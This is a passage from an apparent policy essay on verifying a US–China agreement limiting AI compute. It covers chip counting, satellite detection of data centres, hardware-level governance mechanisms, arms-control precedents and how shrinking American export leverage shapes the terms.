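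The agreement's safeguards, however, would cover risk assessment, security and the reporting of large training runs. They would not set mutual compute limits, so the United States could comply and still build as many data centres as it liked. Belfield also expected the agency to begin among American allies, without China, because of the two countries' rivalry, Beijing's objections to the controls and Western fears of espionage. Beijing could call the agreement discriminatory, as it once did the Non-Proliferation Treaty, especially since the members would be the countries that already restrict chip exports to China.

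Belfield acknowledges that objection. He also accepts that denying China chips encourages smuggling and domestic chipmaking, but wrote in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. His judgement about smuggling now looks weak, given Epoch AI's estimates.

### What inspectors can check now

Inspectors could begin counting chips almost at once. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors visiting data centres, counting the hardware and installing cameras to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. This requires access but no new technology, whereas most of the other methods they survey need years of research first.

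Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: monitoring declared chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are feasible, partly because so few companies make advanced chips. Their analysis leaves out politics, and for China the second task would mean inspectors at SMIC and the memory factories.

They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources, Epoch AI located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It attributed 1.12 million chips to China without tracing them to a company. If those chips were similar to H100s, about 112 data centres at the 10-megawatt threshold could hold them all.

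Smuggled chips are another problem, because Beijing would have to declare hardware that its companies were never supposed to have. An amnesty for the buyers would make an honest declaration more likely. Without one, a ten-to-one ratio might be based on a false figure for China's compute.

Checking what chips compute is much harder than counting them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records are ready now, as is software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic. The software has reached 95 per cent accuracy on cooperative systems, but nobody has systematically tested it against users trying to disguise their work. The tools a treaty would need most, including meters built into chips and mathematical proofs of what a training run did, are the least mature. Ansari cites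 an estimate that the on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use.

### When inspection is itself a threat

Even counting chips requires letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such access is the main obstacle to limiting arms. Each side needs to see enough to catch cheating, but what it sees may also help it plan an attack or discover a weakness. If the inspectors need to see more than the host can safely show, no agreement is possible, even one that would leave both sides better off.

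Their starkest case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors at his palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. He feared that the United States would use the visits to help overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

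Governments have verified past arms treaties without giving inspectors unlimited access. The naval treaties between the world wars limited large warships, which took years to build in plain view, so spies could count them and inspectors weren't needed. In the first INF talks, the United States asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The final treaty limited inspections to particular sites, and a sensor at the missile plant could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the others made there.

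Satellites can see the largest data centres, as they can warships. Smaller ones can't be checked this way, and an inspector inside one might learn which parts of the government use it. Coe and Vaynman expect this conflict between verification and secrecy to be sharper when the limited item has civilian uses and when the host is a secretive state, both of which are true of Chinese AI.

Vaynman went further with Tristan Volpe in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are too entangled to inspect without exposing algorithms, training data and military secrets. They therefore consider an atomic energy agency for AI fundamentally flawed, since its inspectors might learn a great deal about a country's other forces, whereas nuclear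 inspectors learn little. The objection is strongest against rules about what models may do. An inspector who only counts chips needs to see the racks, and the host could keep the code and the customer list hidden, much as the INF sensor protected information about other missiles.

Coe and Vaynman also point out that a looser limit needs less inspection, because the same amount of cheating makes less difference. In the worked example, five hidden units would increase China's compute by half under a cap of 10, but by only a tenth under a cap of 50. The low caps that Washington would prefer therefore need the most inspection, which Beijing would least want. Higher caps bring Gan's problem instead, because China could sprint faster with more chips.

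Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that agreement can become possible when political change inside a country, such as a new leader, creates uncertainty. Governments that expect deception may then take a calculated risk on a treaty with intensive inspection. The INF Treaty, which followed Gorbachev's rise to power, fits that pattern.

### What shrinking leverage does to the terms

On Epoch AI's estimates, American chips will keep much of their value to Beijing until about 2029. On the timeline Ansari cites, chip meters would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034 if engineers began work today. Fitting monitoring devices to existing chips may be faster. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind in under two years, but in 2026 Ansari still classed such devices as lacking working prototypes. A bargain struck while the controls still matter would therefore have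 to limit the number of chips installed at large declared sites, which people can count, and would not reliably limit what those chips compute.

Falling chip values also weaken the leverage from selling in instalments. Suppose Washington sells one batch a year for four years, and Chinese substitutes reduce the value of each American chip to Beijing by a fifth every year. The fourth batch would be worth about half as much as the first, so the threat to withhold it would be weakest when China held the most American chips. Washington could shorten the schedule, but inspectors would have less time between batches. Or it could put newer chips in the later batches, which would hold their value better but add more to China's compute.

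The United States can do some of the preparation without China. Belfield's registry needs only six companies to take part, all American or Taiwanese, and it would help enforce the present controls even if talks never began. Starting it early would leave less to build later, when US leverage is already declining.

Only a cap on Chinese chip output would slow the loss of American leverage, and Beijing would ask far more than 20 units in return. Without that cap, Beijing would have less reason to keep the agreement once Chinese factories could make enough chips to reach the country's compute limit without American sales.
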